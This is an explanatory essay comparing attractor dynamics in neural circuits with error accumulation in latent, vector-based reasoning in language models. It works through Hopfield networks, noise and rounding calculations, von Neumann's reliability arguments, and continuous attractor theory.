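# What attractor dynamics in brains suggest about latent reasoning in language models

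## Attractors, noise, and reasoning in tokens or vectors

Attractor dynamics is a theory of how networks of neurons hold on to information. A single neuron holds information only briefly, but neurons that excite one another in the right arrangement can settle into a pattern of activity and stay there after the input that started it has gone. In latent reasoning, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) works through several steps of a problem in internal lists of numbers instead of writing the steps out as words. Attractor dynamics is relevant to latent reasoning because small errors may build up in a long calculation with continuous numbers. Some attractor networks remove small errors, and written words may do the same for a language model.

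### Attractors in networks of neurons

Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, begin with a dynamical system, which is a set of variables and the rules by which they change over time. The system's state is the values of all its variables at one moment. For a network of neurons, researchers usually simplify the state to one number per neuron, its firing rate. A fixed point is a state that stays the same after another step of the dynamics. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns after a small disturbance, and its basin is the set of all starting states from which the system ends up there. For a ball on hilly ground, the valley floors are attractors and the slopes around each valley are its basin. A hilltop is a fixed point but not an attractor, because the slightest push sends a ball balanced there rolling away.

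*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) showed how to build such a landscape out of neurons. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (0), and every pair of neurons has a connection with its own strength. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the strength of the connection between two neurons if they have the same value in the pattern, and subtracts 1 if they differ. The neurons then update one at a time in random order. Each adds up the strengths of its connections to the neurons that are on, then switches on if the sum is above zero, switches off if it is below zero, and stays as it is if the sum is zero.

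A network of four neurons shows how this works. Storing the pattern 1100 sets the connections between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4 to +1, and the other four connections to −1. In the state 1100, neurons 1 and 2 each receive +1 and stay on, and neurons 3 and 4 each receive −2 and stay off, so the state is a fixed point. If an error switches neuron 3 on, the state becomes 1110. Neuron 3 still receives −2, so it switches off at its next update. Neuron 4 receives −1 and stays off, and neurons 1 and 2 receive 0 and stay on, so the network returns to 1100. It also returns to 1100 from the other three states that differ from it in a single neuron, so 1100 is an attractor.

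0011 is also an attractor, although nobody stored it, because a pattern and its opposite produce the same connections. The two attractors and their immediate neighbours make up ten of the sixteen possible states. One of the other six is 0000, the hilltop, where no neuron receives any input and so nothing changes. Switching on neuron 1 from there sends the network to 1100, and switching on neuron 3 sends it to 0011. From the remaining five states, the outcome depends on which neuron happens to update first.

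Hopfield also gave the landscape a height, which he wrote as

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ (summed over all i ≠ j),

where Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, and Vᵢ is the value of neuron i. In the example E is −1 at both attractors, 0 at 0000 and +1 at 1110. When connections are the same in both directions, every change of a neuron lowers E, so the network must eventually come to rest.

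Larger networks settle into stored patterns less reliably. Hopfield simulated 30 neurons with five stored patterns and started them from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its opposite, and about 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Starting from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, the network reached the nearest one more than 90 per cent of the time when five or fewer neurons were wrong, but only about 20 per cent of the time when twelve were wrong. Once the number of stored patterns reaches roughly 0.15 times the number of neurons, the network recalls about half of them with severe errors.

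Noise adds a further limit. Suppose that each of the four neurons has a 1 per cent chance of flipping by accident before the network can repair itself. The network repairs any single flip, but two or more can carry it out of the basin. The chance of at least one flip is about 3.9 per cent, while the chance of two or more is about 0.06 per cent. Repair therefore makes the network much more reliable, but over enough time two or more flips will occur before it can repair them. Khona and Fiete likewise note that noise can drive a brain circuit out of an attractor.

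The network above has discrete attractors, which are stable states with nothing stable in between. They suit a memory for one of several items, but they can hold a graded value, such as the angle of the head or the brightness of a lamp, only by rounding it.

A continuous attractor can store a continuous value. For example, suppose two neurons can have any level of activity, and each adopts the average of the two at every step. Activities of 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.6 and 0.6, and stay there. Any pair of equal values is a fixed point, and these fixed points form a line. The next step removes any difference that noise creates between the neurons, but if noise moves both to 0.61, they stay there, because 0.61 is as stable as 0.6. Such shifts add up, so the stored value wanders at random, which physicists call diffusion. Other networks have a ring or a sheet of stable states instead of a line. In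 a ring network, a bump of activity can rest at any position around the circle.

Some states decay so slowly that they look stable. If each neuron in the pair took 0.99 times the average, an activity of 0.6 would still be at 0.57 after five steps, but it would fall to 0.22 after 100 steps and continue towards zero. This is why Khona and Fiete stress that networks of this kind need finely tuned feedback, and why persistent activity alone is weak evidence for an attractor. They also look for whether the network's states stay within a small part of the space available to them and return to it after being disturbed. Finally, they require that no changing external input holds the activity in place. This last condition is hard to apply to language models, because every new token is a new input.

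### Reasoning in tokens

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) describes how they generate text. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and starts again from the first layer.

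The number of layers in a model limits how many operations can build on one another before it picks a token, because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. This limit stays the same however long the question is. A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out in tokens before its answer, gets around this limit.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested the effect by giving small transformers a series of reorderings of five objects and having them work out the combined result. Without a chain of thought, their accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among the five objects. Models that wrote down the running arrangement after each reordering could solve the task even with few layers. A third group learned to predict the same running arrangements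 but never received them back as input, and it did worse than the group with a chain. The extra training on intermediate steps therefore cannot account for the whole gain, much of which came from feeding the intermediate results back in.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a written token re-enters at the bottom of the stack and can use all the layers again. They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. In their construction, the model uses attention at each step to look up the earlier values it needs, works out one gate, and writes down its value.

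A transformer passes more than a token from one step to the next. It also keeps activations, the internal numbers it computed at earlier positions, in a store called the KV cache, which attention reads at every layer. These numbers are continuous and far outnumber the tokens, so a model that reasons in tokens is not purely discrete.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that only higher layers can read what a given layer has stored. In a model with 50 layers, a result from layer 30 at one position can influence layer 31 and above at later positions, but never layer 5. After at most 50 such moves upward, the result reaches the top layer and can return to lower layers only through a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written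 text at some point.

The stored activations are also determined by the text. If you erase them and give the model the same tokens again, it will compute the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences. In a standard transformer, continuous computation therefore runs through at most the full stack of layers before the model chooses a token and begins the next pass.

### Reasoning in vectors

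Latent reasoning removes some of those choices. Some writers call it neuralese, since the vectors are a kind of language that people cannot read. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two designs that commentators often conflate.

In vector feedback, the last internal vector at one position replaces the token as the input at the next. Coconut, a modified version of the small model GPT-2, is the best-known example. Newer variants feed back the vector along with the token, so the model still writes ordinary text. Wang and colleagues combine the two through a learned gate, while *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) adds the vector to the token's input and also feeds back results from inside the layers.

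A model with recurrent depth, which engineers call a looped model, applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, described a simple example in September 2026. The Nanbeige4.2-3B model sends its vectors through 22 blocks of layers and then through the same 22 again, for 44 blocks in all. A model from the University of Maryland has eight layers and repeats the middle four. With 25 repetitions, the computation is 104 layers deep. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses some recurrent depth too (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

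The table follows the formal definitions in Xu and Sato (2025), *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, and adds the newer variants.

| Design | One step | What it hands to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One pass through all the layers | The chosen token |
| Vector feedback | One pass through all the layers | The last internal vector, in some designs together with the token |
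| Recurrent depth | One pass through the repeated layers | The vectors from that pass; after the final pass, the chosen token |

In all three designs, later positions can also read the stored activations of earlier ones. Vector feedback lets each step pass more information to the next but, as Wang and colleagues note, does not lengthen the chain of dependent operations, which still grows by one stack of layers per step. Recurrent depth lengthens the computation behind each token, but if the model then writes a token, the path back to the bottom of the stack can carry no more information than before.

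Recurrent depth is also closer than vector feedback to the textbook setting for an attractor, in which the state changes while the input stays constant. The Maryland model feeds the same initial representation of the text into the repeated layers on every pass. In some variants of vector feedback, a new token arrives along with the vector, so the input changes at every step.

The main reason for wanting a wider channel than tokens is that a vector can hold far more bits. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. An internal vector has thousands of components, and 4,000 of them at 16 bits each take up 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which takes a similar comparison from the forecast AI 2027, splits the loss of information into two stages. The model first reduces the vector to probabilities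 over tokens, and then samples a single token. If it gives one continuation 60 per cent and another 40, the text includes the one it picked but not how close the choice was.

The ratio of 4,000 overstates the practical difference between tokens and vectors. It compares how much information each can hold, but nobody has shown that a model fills a vector with information that later steps can use. A model that reasons in tokens can also write more of them, and its stored activations already carry a good deal of information forward to the higher layers.

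Still, the extra room should help on some tasks. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but these fit into ten rounds if one adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of thought can carry out such a calculation in a number of steps proportional to the number of additions, and that both forms of latent reasoning can do it in a number proportional to the number of rounds. Their proof lets the vectors grow with the problem so that one state can hold all the intermediate results, but no real model's vectors can grow indefinitely. They also find that choosing tokens at random lets a chain of thought estimate certain counts that latent reasoning without randomness cannot estimate.

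This leaves open whether a long calculation in vectors would stay accurate. Picking a token replaces a graded value with a member of a finite set. This discretisation removes any error too small to change the choice. A vector fed straight back into the model keeps its small errors unless the model's own dynamics remove them. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* compares tokens to digital relays on a telephone line and vectors to analogue ones, and expects models to need the digital kind. Brains are an obvious test case because people manage long trains of thought with noisy neurons. Do brains keep long reasoning stable using discrete attractors, and if so, is that a reason for language models to keep their tokens?

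## The argument that long reasoning needs discrete states

The essay that compares tokens to telephone relays is about language models, but one reader extended the idea to brains in a reply. The reader argued that people can do mathematics and logic very reliably, even though neurons are noisy, because they think in discrete symbols. Together, the essay and the reply give an argument with five premises and a conclusion.

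1. Each step of a long chain of reasoning adds a little error.
2. In a continuous state, these errors accumulate.
3. Discretisation removes small errors at each step, before they can accumulate.
4. Brains use discrete states for this reason.
5. Tokens do the same for language models.
6. Language models will therefore keep reasoning in tokens.

The essay compares choosing a token to relaying a signal on a digital telephone line. On an analogue line, each relay station amplifies the noise from the cable along with the signal, so the noise grows from station to station. A digital station identifies which symbol the previous station sent and transmits a fresh copy, so it passes on none of the noise except when it occasionally misidentifies a symbol. In this comparison, a pass through the model's layers is a stretch of cable, and the vocabulary is the list of permitted symbols.

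The essay also claims that discrete errors are easier to find. An engineer can identify the digital relay that sent a wrong symbol, but on an analogue line every station adds a little noise, so none is clearly at fault. Similarly, a model can reread its written reasoning, find the token where it went wrong and try another.

Another reader asked why errors should build up over many passes through the layers but not within one long pass, which is also continuous. The author replied that the difference is one of degree, that three passes without a token might be fine but hundreds would not be, and that the best design lies between fully discrete and fully continuous. The argument therefore depends on how large the errors are and how often something removes them.

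### A value that must survive 100 steps

Suppose a calculation has to carry the number 5 through 100 steps, and the result is useful only if it is within 0.5 of 5. Each step adds a random Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so about two thirds of the errors are within 0.1 of zero.

Without correction, the errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, the total's standard deviation is 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the value ends more than 0.5 from the correct value about 62 per cent of the time.

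If the calculation rounds to the nearest whole number after every step, a step causes a mistake only if its own error exceeds 0.5, which is five standard deviations. This happens in about 6 of every 10 million steps, and so in about 6 of every 100,000 runs. The rounded value takes about 1.2 million steps to reach an even chance of a mistake, whereas the uncorrected value has an even chance of being outside the limit after about 55.

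Rounding loses this advantage quickly as the noise grows.

| Standard deviation of the error per step | Runs that end more than 0.5 off without correction | Runs with at least one rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62% | 0.006% |
| 0.15 | 74% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 99% |

At 0.25, only about 1 per cent of runs avoid a rounding error. In some of the others, upward and downward errors cancel, so the rounded value still ends at 5 in about 19 per cent of runs overall. The uncorrected value ends within the limit in 16 per cent, so rounding now helps very little.

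Rounding also works here only because the true value is a whole number. If it were 5.4, the first rounding would introduce an error of 0.4. The permitted values have to match the values the calculation needs. Another objection posted under the essay was that if discreteness helps, then quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers more coarsely, should improve the model. The author answered that engineers usually quantise a model after training, so it has had no chance to learn to use the permitted values.

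In a real calculation, a step may also enlarge or shrink the errors it inherits. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) gives a formula for this in chains of reasoning. For a single number that starts without error, it becomes

variance after N steps = σ² (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ²⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾),

where σ is the standard deviation of the new error at each step, and ρ is the factor by which a step multiplies an existing error. The example above has ρ = 1. If each step enlarges errors by 5 per cent, so that ρ = 1.05, the standard deviation after 100 steps is about 41 instead of 1. If ρ = 0.9, it never exceeds 0.23, however long the chain.

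Shrinking the errors at each step doesn't preserve a stored value if the value shrinks too. If each step multiplies the whole state by 0.9, a stored value of 5 becomes 0.00013 after 100 steps, and multiplying it back up would enlarge the noise by the same factor. Discrete attractors avoid this loss of information because each basin contracts towards its own value, so a state near 5 goes to 5 and a state near 6 goes to 6.

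A contracting system can also keep a value if its input supplies the value again at every step. If each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and then adds 0.5, the state stays near 5 with a standard deviation of at most 0.23. Rereading the question supplies a language model with the question's numbers again, but not with an intermediate result that exists only in the model's current vector.

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) turns the argument into a theorem about latent reasoning. If each step expands errors, they grow exponentially along the chain, whereas choosing the most probable token resets them. As the paper notes, errors still accumulate when the steps do not expand them, but the total stays bounded if every step contracts them, as with ρ = 0.9. The theorem is therefore a problem for a latent reasoner only if its trained steps preserve or enlarge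 errors in the information it needs.

Redundancy also protects against accumulated error. Suppose 100 components each carry a copy of the value, with independent errors, and every step replaces all the copies with their average. The error per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and even without rounding, the value ends outside the limit in only about 6 of every 10 million runs. A continuous state can therefore last for any fixed number of steps if there are enough copies.

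With redundancy alone, a chain 100 times as long needs 100 times as many copies. When rounding is added, doubling the copies makes errors several hundred thousand times rarer. The claim that long reasoning needs discrete states is therefore too strong, but discrete states greatly reduce the number of copies needed for exact reasoning over very long chains.

### Precedents in computing

Engineers faced the same problem with the first computers. In *The Computer & the Brain*, John von Neumann (1958) asked why these machines worked to 10 or 12 decimal places when their data were rarely accurate to more than three or four. Random errors accumulate too slowly to be the reason. They grow with the square root of the number of operations, so it would take about 10¹⁸ operations to reduce a precision of 12 decimals to three, and the fastest machines of the time performed about 10¹⁰ on one problem.

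The reason was that later operations amplify earlier errors. Von Neumann calculated that if each step enlarges an error by 5 per cent, 425 steps enlarge it a billion times. This is the formula above with ρ = 1.05. Because errors compound in this way, the growth factor can matter more than the amount of noise.

Von Neumann then turned to the brain. Neurons signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, which allows a precision of only two or three decimals. He knew of no computer that could do serious work at that precision. He concluded that the brain uses shorter chains of operations than human mathematics does, rather than that it must keep restoring its signals to discrete values. His example was the retina, which substantially reorganises an image in three successive steps. He also saw an advantage in the brain's code: losing a pulse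 changes a firing rate far less than losing a digit can change a number.

In the best-known early comparison of brains and computers, von Neumann accepted that errors build up but did not conclude that brains discretise. He did leave room for discrete symbols at a higher level, suggesting that the mathematics people do consciously may be a secondary language built on a different one that the brain uses.

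Von Neumann had already described how unreliable parts could support a long calculation. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of lines that should all be on or all be off. A "restoring organ" then takes majority votes among the lines, three at a time. If 10 per cent of the lines are wrong and the voting itself is perfect, only about 2.8 per cent are wrong after one round and 0.23 per cent after two. If the lines are evenly split, so are the votes. All on and all off are thus discrete attractors, and the even split is an unstable equilibrium between them.

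A system can restore its signals less often and compute with continuous quantities in between. The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar concluded in *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) that this mixture makes the best use of resources, and that the brain probably works this way, which would help explain how it runs on about 12 watts.

Sarpeshkar explains the trade-off in a patent he filed the following year, *Analog computation device using separated analog signals*. He writes that an analogue circuit can add two 8-bit numbers on a single wire, while a typical digital circuit needs 224 transistors. Going from 8 to 16 bits, however, multiplies the power or area needed for the addition by about 65,000 in the analogue circuit and only by two in the digital one.

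Sarpeshkar's design splits an 8-bit number over four wires, so each wire carries one of only four levels. The signals pass through several analogue stages (three in his example), and then a circuit returns each signal to the nearest of the four levels, which he calls discrete attractor states. He puts the chance of an error at about one in a trillion if the noise is less than one sixteenth of the distance between levels.

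A transformer that writes a chain of thought has a similar structure, with many continuous layers followed by a discrete choice. The comparison does not show how many passes a model should make before each choice. In the 100-step example, rounding after every third step instead of every step would raise the share of runs with an error from 0.006 per cent to about 12 per cent. But if the error per step were 0.01 instead of 0.1, rounding once after all 100 steps would be enough. The case for a token after every pass therefore depends on how much error a pass adds, and neither the essay nor its readers give a measurement.

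### Errors that tokens remove, and errors they keep or create

The essay uses "noise" for every source of error in a pass, including limited computation, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs. Hardly any of this is random, because a model computes the same vectors whenever it processes the same text. Its errors are mostly systematic, meaning that it repeats the same mistake in the same situation.

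Systematic errors can accumulate faster than random ones. If every step in the example adds exactly 0.1, the uncorrected value is off by 10 after 100 steps. Rounding after each step removes these errors, because each is smaller than 0.5. But if every step adds 0.6, the uncorrected value ends 60 too high and the rounded one ends 100 too high, because each rounding turns 0.6 into 1. Discretisation therefore corrects small errors, whether random or systematic, but not large ones. It doesn't help a model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 54, because 54 is already a discrete value.

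Tokens do help with small errors. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the internal vectors of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, while it solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One version of the model used Coconut's method, which keeps all the reasoning in vectors. Another used VITAL, which writes out some of the steps as tokens, and its accuracy fell less as the noise increased. But this noise is the kind of error that tokens are best at removing, and because it was added deliberately, the test does not show how many such errors a latent reasoner makes on its own.

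Long latent reasoning may produce fewer errors than the argument assumes, because neural networks tolerate small computing errors well. Murmann (2020) notes that adding noise during training makes them more tolerant still. However, he was writing about running networks on analogue chips, and a network that tolerates an error in one calculation may not tolerate errors in hundreds of consecutive calculations.

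*LaTER* (2026) looked for drift more directly. It let Qwen3-14B and two other reasoning models continue reasoning in vectors instead of tokens, and checked which token each vector would have produced, without feeding that token back. After some steps, the vectors often decoded to the markers these models use to end their reasoning or their text. Arbitrary drift would be unlikely to produce these markers so often, although a model can also stop in an orderly way with the wrong answer.

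Choosing a token can also introduce an error, because models often sample at random. If a chain has 100 steps at which only one token is right, and the model gives that token a probability of 99 per cent each time, it makes every choice correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Always taking the most probable token avoids these sampling errors, but the model must still pick one option when two are almost equally likely.

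A token differs from a telephone relay because the relay recovers a symbol that the previous station definitely sent, whereas a model in the middle of a problem may not have settled on an answer yet. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model with continuous inputs can follow several lines of reasoning at once, an ability it loses when it samples a single token. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* likewise finds that continuous states help with exploring alternatives, although they hurt exact calculation.

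According to the essay, a model can correct wrong tokens because it can reread them and go back. But as one reader pointed out, if the model doesn't detect a mistake, it builds on it. A latent reasoner could also check its work by computing a result in two ways and comparing them, or go back by storing an earlier vector and returning to it. Written steps make mistakes easier to locate, but that doesn't show that correction is impossible with vectors.

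Tokens also don't guarantee that a long chain of reasoning stays reliable. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a single chain of tokens becomes unreliable beyond a critical length. It proposes dividing the work into shorter segments and connecting them in a branching structure. The paper calls this discretisation too, but the discrete units are the segments rather than individual tokens. If the paper is right, choosing tokens removes small errors within each step, but something else has to correct the larger errors in the chain.

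### Noise does not create attractors

Neurons signal with limited precision, so one can describe the brain's information processing equally well as continuous and noisy or as discrete. The noise therefore doesn't establish that brains use discrete states, though the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith came close to arguing this when he criticised dynamicism, the view that thinking is a continuous process and therefore quite unlike computation. *Attractive and In-Discrete* (Eliasmith, 2001) pointed out that a neuron cannot pass on an exact real number, because the timing of its spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send) varies, as does the amount of chemical transmitter that each spike releases. The paper cited measurements of about 3 to 7 bits per spike, enough to distinguish 8 to 128 values.

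A critic took this to mean that the process in the neurons must be discrete. In *Discreteness and Relevance* (2002), Eliasmith replied that he was claiming only that a complete *description* of the process could be discrete.

The difference matters here because describing a system in discrete states doesn't remove its errors. In the 100-step example, noise of 0.1 makes it impossible to tell 5.00 from 5.01 reliably. Recording the value to the nearest 0.1 would lose very little, but the value itself would keep wandering. Noise limits how many states an observer or another neuron can tell apart, but it does not pull the system back to any of them.

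Eliasmith compared neurons to transistors, continuous devices that engineers treat as having two states. A transistor's output follows an S-shaped curve as its input rises. Near the flat ends of the curve, a small change in the input hardly affects the output, so a chain of transistors keeps restoring the signal. A brain circuit would need a similar feature to have discrete attractors, and measuring how noisy the circuit is will not show whether it has that feature.

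Discrete attractors would also leave no obvious place for degrees of belief. Eliasmith quotes the mathematician David Mumford's point that a system cannot be partly in one basin and partly in another. If each concept were an attractor, thinking would resemble classical logic. Eliasmith replies that large networks can represent probabilities, which makes the boundaries between concepts less sharp. A brain might therefore use discrete states for some parts of a problem and graded ones for others.

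Restoration can also move a noisy signal towards a graded pattern rather than one of a few isolated states. Douglas, Mahowald and Martin proposed in *Hybrid Analog-Digital Architectures For Neuromorphic Systems* (1994) that the visual cortex does this, using a pattern stored in its connections. They simulated 40 neurons that each respond best to a line at a particular angle. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another, and all 40 share the same inhibition. The network amplifies the part of a noisy input that fits the stored pattern and suppresses the rest, which leaves a smooth hill of activity centred near the angle of the line.

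Douglas and colleagues thought that circuits of this kind could support long sequences of operations. Their network corrects the shape of the hill, but noise in the input can still move its centre and so change the angle it represents. A circuit that had to remember the angle would face the same problem as the ring networks described earlier, whose stored values diffuse over time. Whether a brain needs discrete states for a task therefore depends on how far the value drifts before the brain has finished using it.

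### Discrete, verbal and readable

Even if brains rely on discrete attractors for long reasoning, it does not follow that language models need tokens. The argument conflates three properties. A representation is *discrete* if it takes one of a finite set of separate values, *verbal* if it consists of words, and *readable* if a person can tell from it what the system is working out. Ordinary chains of thought usually have all three properties, but other designs have some without the others.

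| What carries the reasoning | Discrete | Verbal | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A weighted mixture of word vectors | No | Partly | Partly |
| A model's private code of 500 symbols | Yes | No | No, unless someone decodes it |
| An internal vector that settles into discrete attractors | Yes | No | No, unless someone decodes it |
| An internal vector without discrete attractors | No | No | No, unless someone decodes it |

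*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) trains models to reason with a mixture of word vectors. It feeds a model the average of its candidate words' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and adds controlled noise during training. Given 32 attempts at each problem, models trained this way found a correct answer more often on average than models trained with ordinary tokens. A model can therefore use words to guide its reasoning without choosing a single word at every step.

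The private code comes from the telephone essay itself, which proposes cutting the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 1,000 or even 500 so that the model has to develop a compact language of its own. Such a language would still remove small errors, but people might not understand it. Discreteness alone does not make reasoning readable. Chains of thought are readable mainly because models learn to predict human language, as Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* explains.

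A brain with discrete attractors belongs in the fourth row of the table. Its own dynamics clean up a pattern of activity, and it passes the result to other neurons without having to say or write a word. The reader who raised the example of brains also noted that neurons still represent the symbols, whereas a language model decodes its vector into a token. By the definition used here, such a brain is doing latent reasoning. If it reasons reliably over many steps, it is evidence that latent reasoning can be reliable, and so counts against the conclusion that models must keep their tokens.

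People also talk to themselves and work things out on paper, perhaps because their internal states are not stable enough for long calculations. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists the comparison with humans on both sides of the debate, since language may play a small part in human thought but people still rely on it a great deal. To support tokens in particular, the evidence would have to show that people need words or written symbols where internal attractors fail, not just that the brain has attractors.

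Training might give a latent reasoner discrete attractors in its vectors. The reasoner might not even need its state to settle. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to get stable predictions from the long-run distribution of a looped model's states while the states keep changing. Developers may also keep tokens for economic reasons unrelated to noise, for example because businesses value being able to read a model's reasoning.

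A model could also use tokens only where it needs exact values. In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, a version of VITAL built on another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote a much higher proportion of numbers than a full chain of thought, and fewer function words and punctuation marks. This roughly fits the argument about errors, since a small error can ruin a number but seldom matters to the choice between "so" and "therefore".

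## How far continuous attractors can hold information

The argument for discrete states assumes that errors in a continuous state accumulate. In a continuous attractor, only a small part of the noise accumulates. The state of a network of N neurons can move in N independent directions, and only one of them runs along a line attractor. As Khona and Fiete explain, the network cancels noise in the other directions. It cannot cancel noise along the line because every position there is equally stable, which also lets the line hold a graded value.

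### How the error grows

For the earlier network of neurons that repeatedly adopt their average, the remaining error is easy to calculate. If there are N neurons and noise adds an independent error with variance σ² to each at every step, their common value shifts by the mean of the N errors, which has variance σ²/N. Shifts at different steps are independent, so their variances add up:

variance after T steps = σ²T/N.

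For time that runs continuously, physicists write the variance as 2Dt, where D is the diffusion coefficient.

Burak and Fiete (2012), in *Fundamental limits on persistent activity in networks of noisy neurons*, calculated D for neurons that send their spikes at random moments. It is again inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Higher peak firing rates reduce it too, as Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues (2017) note in *Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory*. Burak and Fiete also proved that D cannot fall below a certain value:

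2D ≥ 1/(Jτ²).

Here τ is the time over which the effect of a spike fades, and J measures how much the network's spikes reveal about the stored value per second. An ideal observer who watched the spikes for a time τ could estimate the value with a variance of about 1/(Jτ). The network renews its state using only those same spikes, so the value must drift by at least that much in each period τ. Fiete gave this intuition for the proof in an interview for *Of noise and neurons* (Dambrot, 2012).

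Adjusting the connections can remove a steady drift in one direction, but not this random part. An observer also gains almost nothing by collecting spikes for much longer than τ, because the value moves in the meantime.

### Diffusion compared with escape

A discrete attractor loses its stored value only when noise pushes the state over the barrier into another basin. The physicist Hendrik Kramers showed in 1940 that the rate of such escapes is roughly proportional to e^(−ΔU/D), where ΔU is the height of the barrier and D is the strength of the noise.

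We can compare the two using a ring of 1,000 neurons that stores an angle, with a variance that grows by 4 square degrees per second. The typical error is 2° after one second and 20° after 100. We then add twelve valleys to the ring, 30° apart, with smooth barriers ten times as high as D. The table gives the average time for the stored angle to move 30° from its starting point at the bottom of a valley.

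| Neurons | Level ring | Ring with twelve valleys |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.8 minutes | 46 hours |
| 2,000 | 7.5 minutes | 113 years |

Doubling the number of neurons halves the diffusion coefficient D. On a level ring, this doubles how long the memory lasts. If the ring has valleys, the time to escape one grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the noise, and halving D doubles that ratio.

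But the valleys can hold only twelve angles. Rounding an arbitrary angle to the nearest of them causes a typical error of almost 9°, and the level ring with 1,000 neurons takes about 19 seconds to drift that far. The continuous attractor is therefore more accurate for a graded value that the network needs for only a few seconds. Discrete states are better if the value is already one of the twelve or has to last for minutes.

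### Fine tuning

Even without noise, a continuous attractor depends on connections of exactly the right strength. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two neurons that each receive a constant input of 1 and inhibit each other with strength 1. If their activities are 0.7 and 0.3, the first neuron's net input is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the second's is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so neither changes. The same holds for any two activities that add up to 1, and these pairs form a line attractor.

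If the inhibition is 1.01 instead, the more active neuron gradually silences the other. Only two stable states are left, each with one neuron fully active and the other silent. If the inhibition is 0.99, the difference between the neurons shrinks until both are at about 0.5, whatever their starting values. An error of 1 per cent makes the difference grow or shrink by a factor of about 2.7 in 100 neuronal time constants. If a neuron's own activity fades in a tenth of a second, that takes ten seconds.

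A discrete attractor is much less delicate. Tilting the ground slightly moves the bottom of a valley, but the valley is still there.

Ring attractors break up in the same way as line attractors. Ságodi and colleagues built a six-neuron version of a published model of the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, then added small random numbers to the connection strengths. The continuous ring collapsed into between 2 and 12 separate fixed points, alternately stable and unstable, so at most six headings remained stable. These discrete attractors arise by accident, and their positions need not match the values the animal has to store.

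A real circuit would have both problems at once. *Stability of working memory in continuous attractor networks* (Seeholzer, Deger and Gerstner, 2019) describes the loss of a stored value as diffusion caused by spikes plus drift caused by random irregularities in the connections. Diffusion grows with the square root of time and a steady drift grows in proportion to time, so drift eventually becomes the larger error. If the ring of 1,000 neurons also drifted by 0.5° per second, both errors would reach 8° after 16 seconds.

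### What survives a small change

Ságodi and colleagues accept that exact continuous attractors will hardly ever exist, but use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to argue that this matters less than it seems. If the network's state returns to the line or ring much faster than it moves along it, a sufficiently small change in the dynamics leaves a line or ring of the same shape close to the original. Nearby states still flow towards this new line or ring. States on it are no longer fixed but move slowly, so it is called a slow manifold.

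On average, the stored value then changes by at most the fastest speed along the manifold multiplied by the elapsed time. In the pair with inhibition of 1.01, the difference between the two activities can be anything from −1 to 1. It changes by at most 0.01 per neuronal time constant, so the error after ten time constants is at most 0.1. The network returns to the line about 200 times as fast as it drifts along the line.

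The theorem covers networks that are close to a continuous attractor, but training might produce quite different solutions. Ságodi and colleagues therefore trained networks of 64 to 256 units either to remember a target's angle or to track a heading from turning speed. All the solutions had a ring-shaped slow manifold. Most of these rings contained separate stable points, and a few networks moved slowly in cycles instead.

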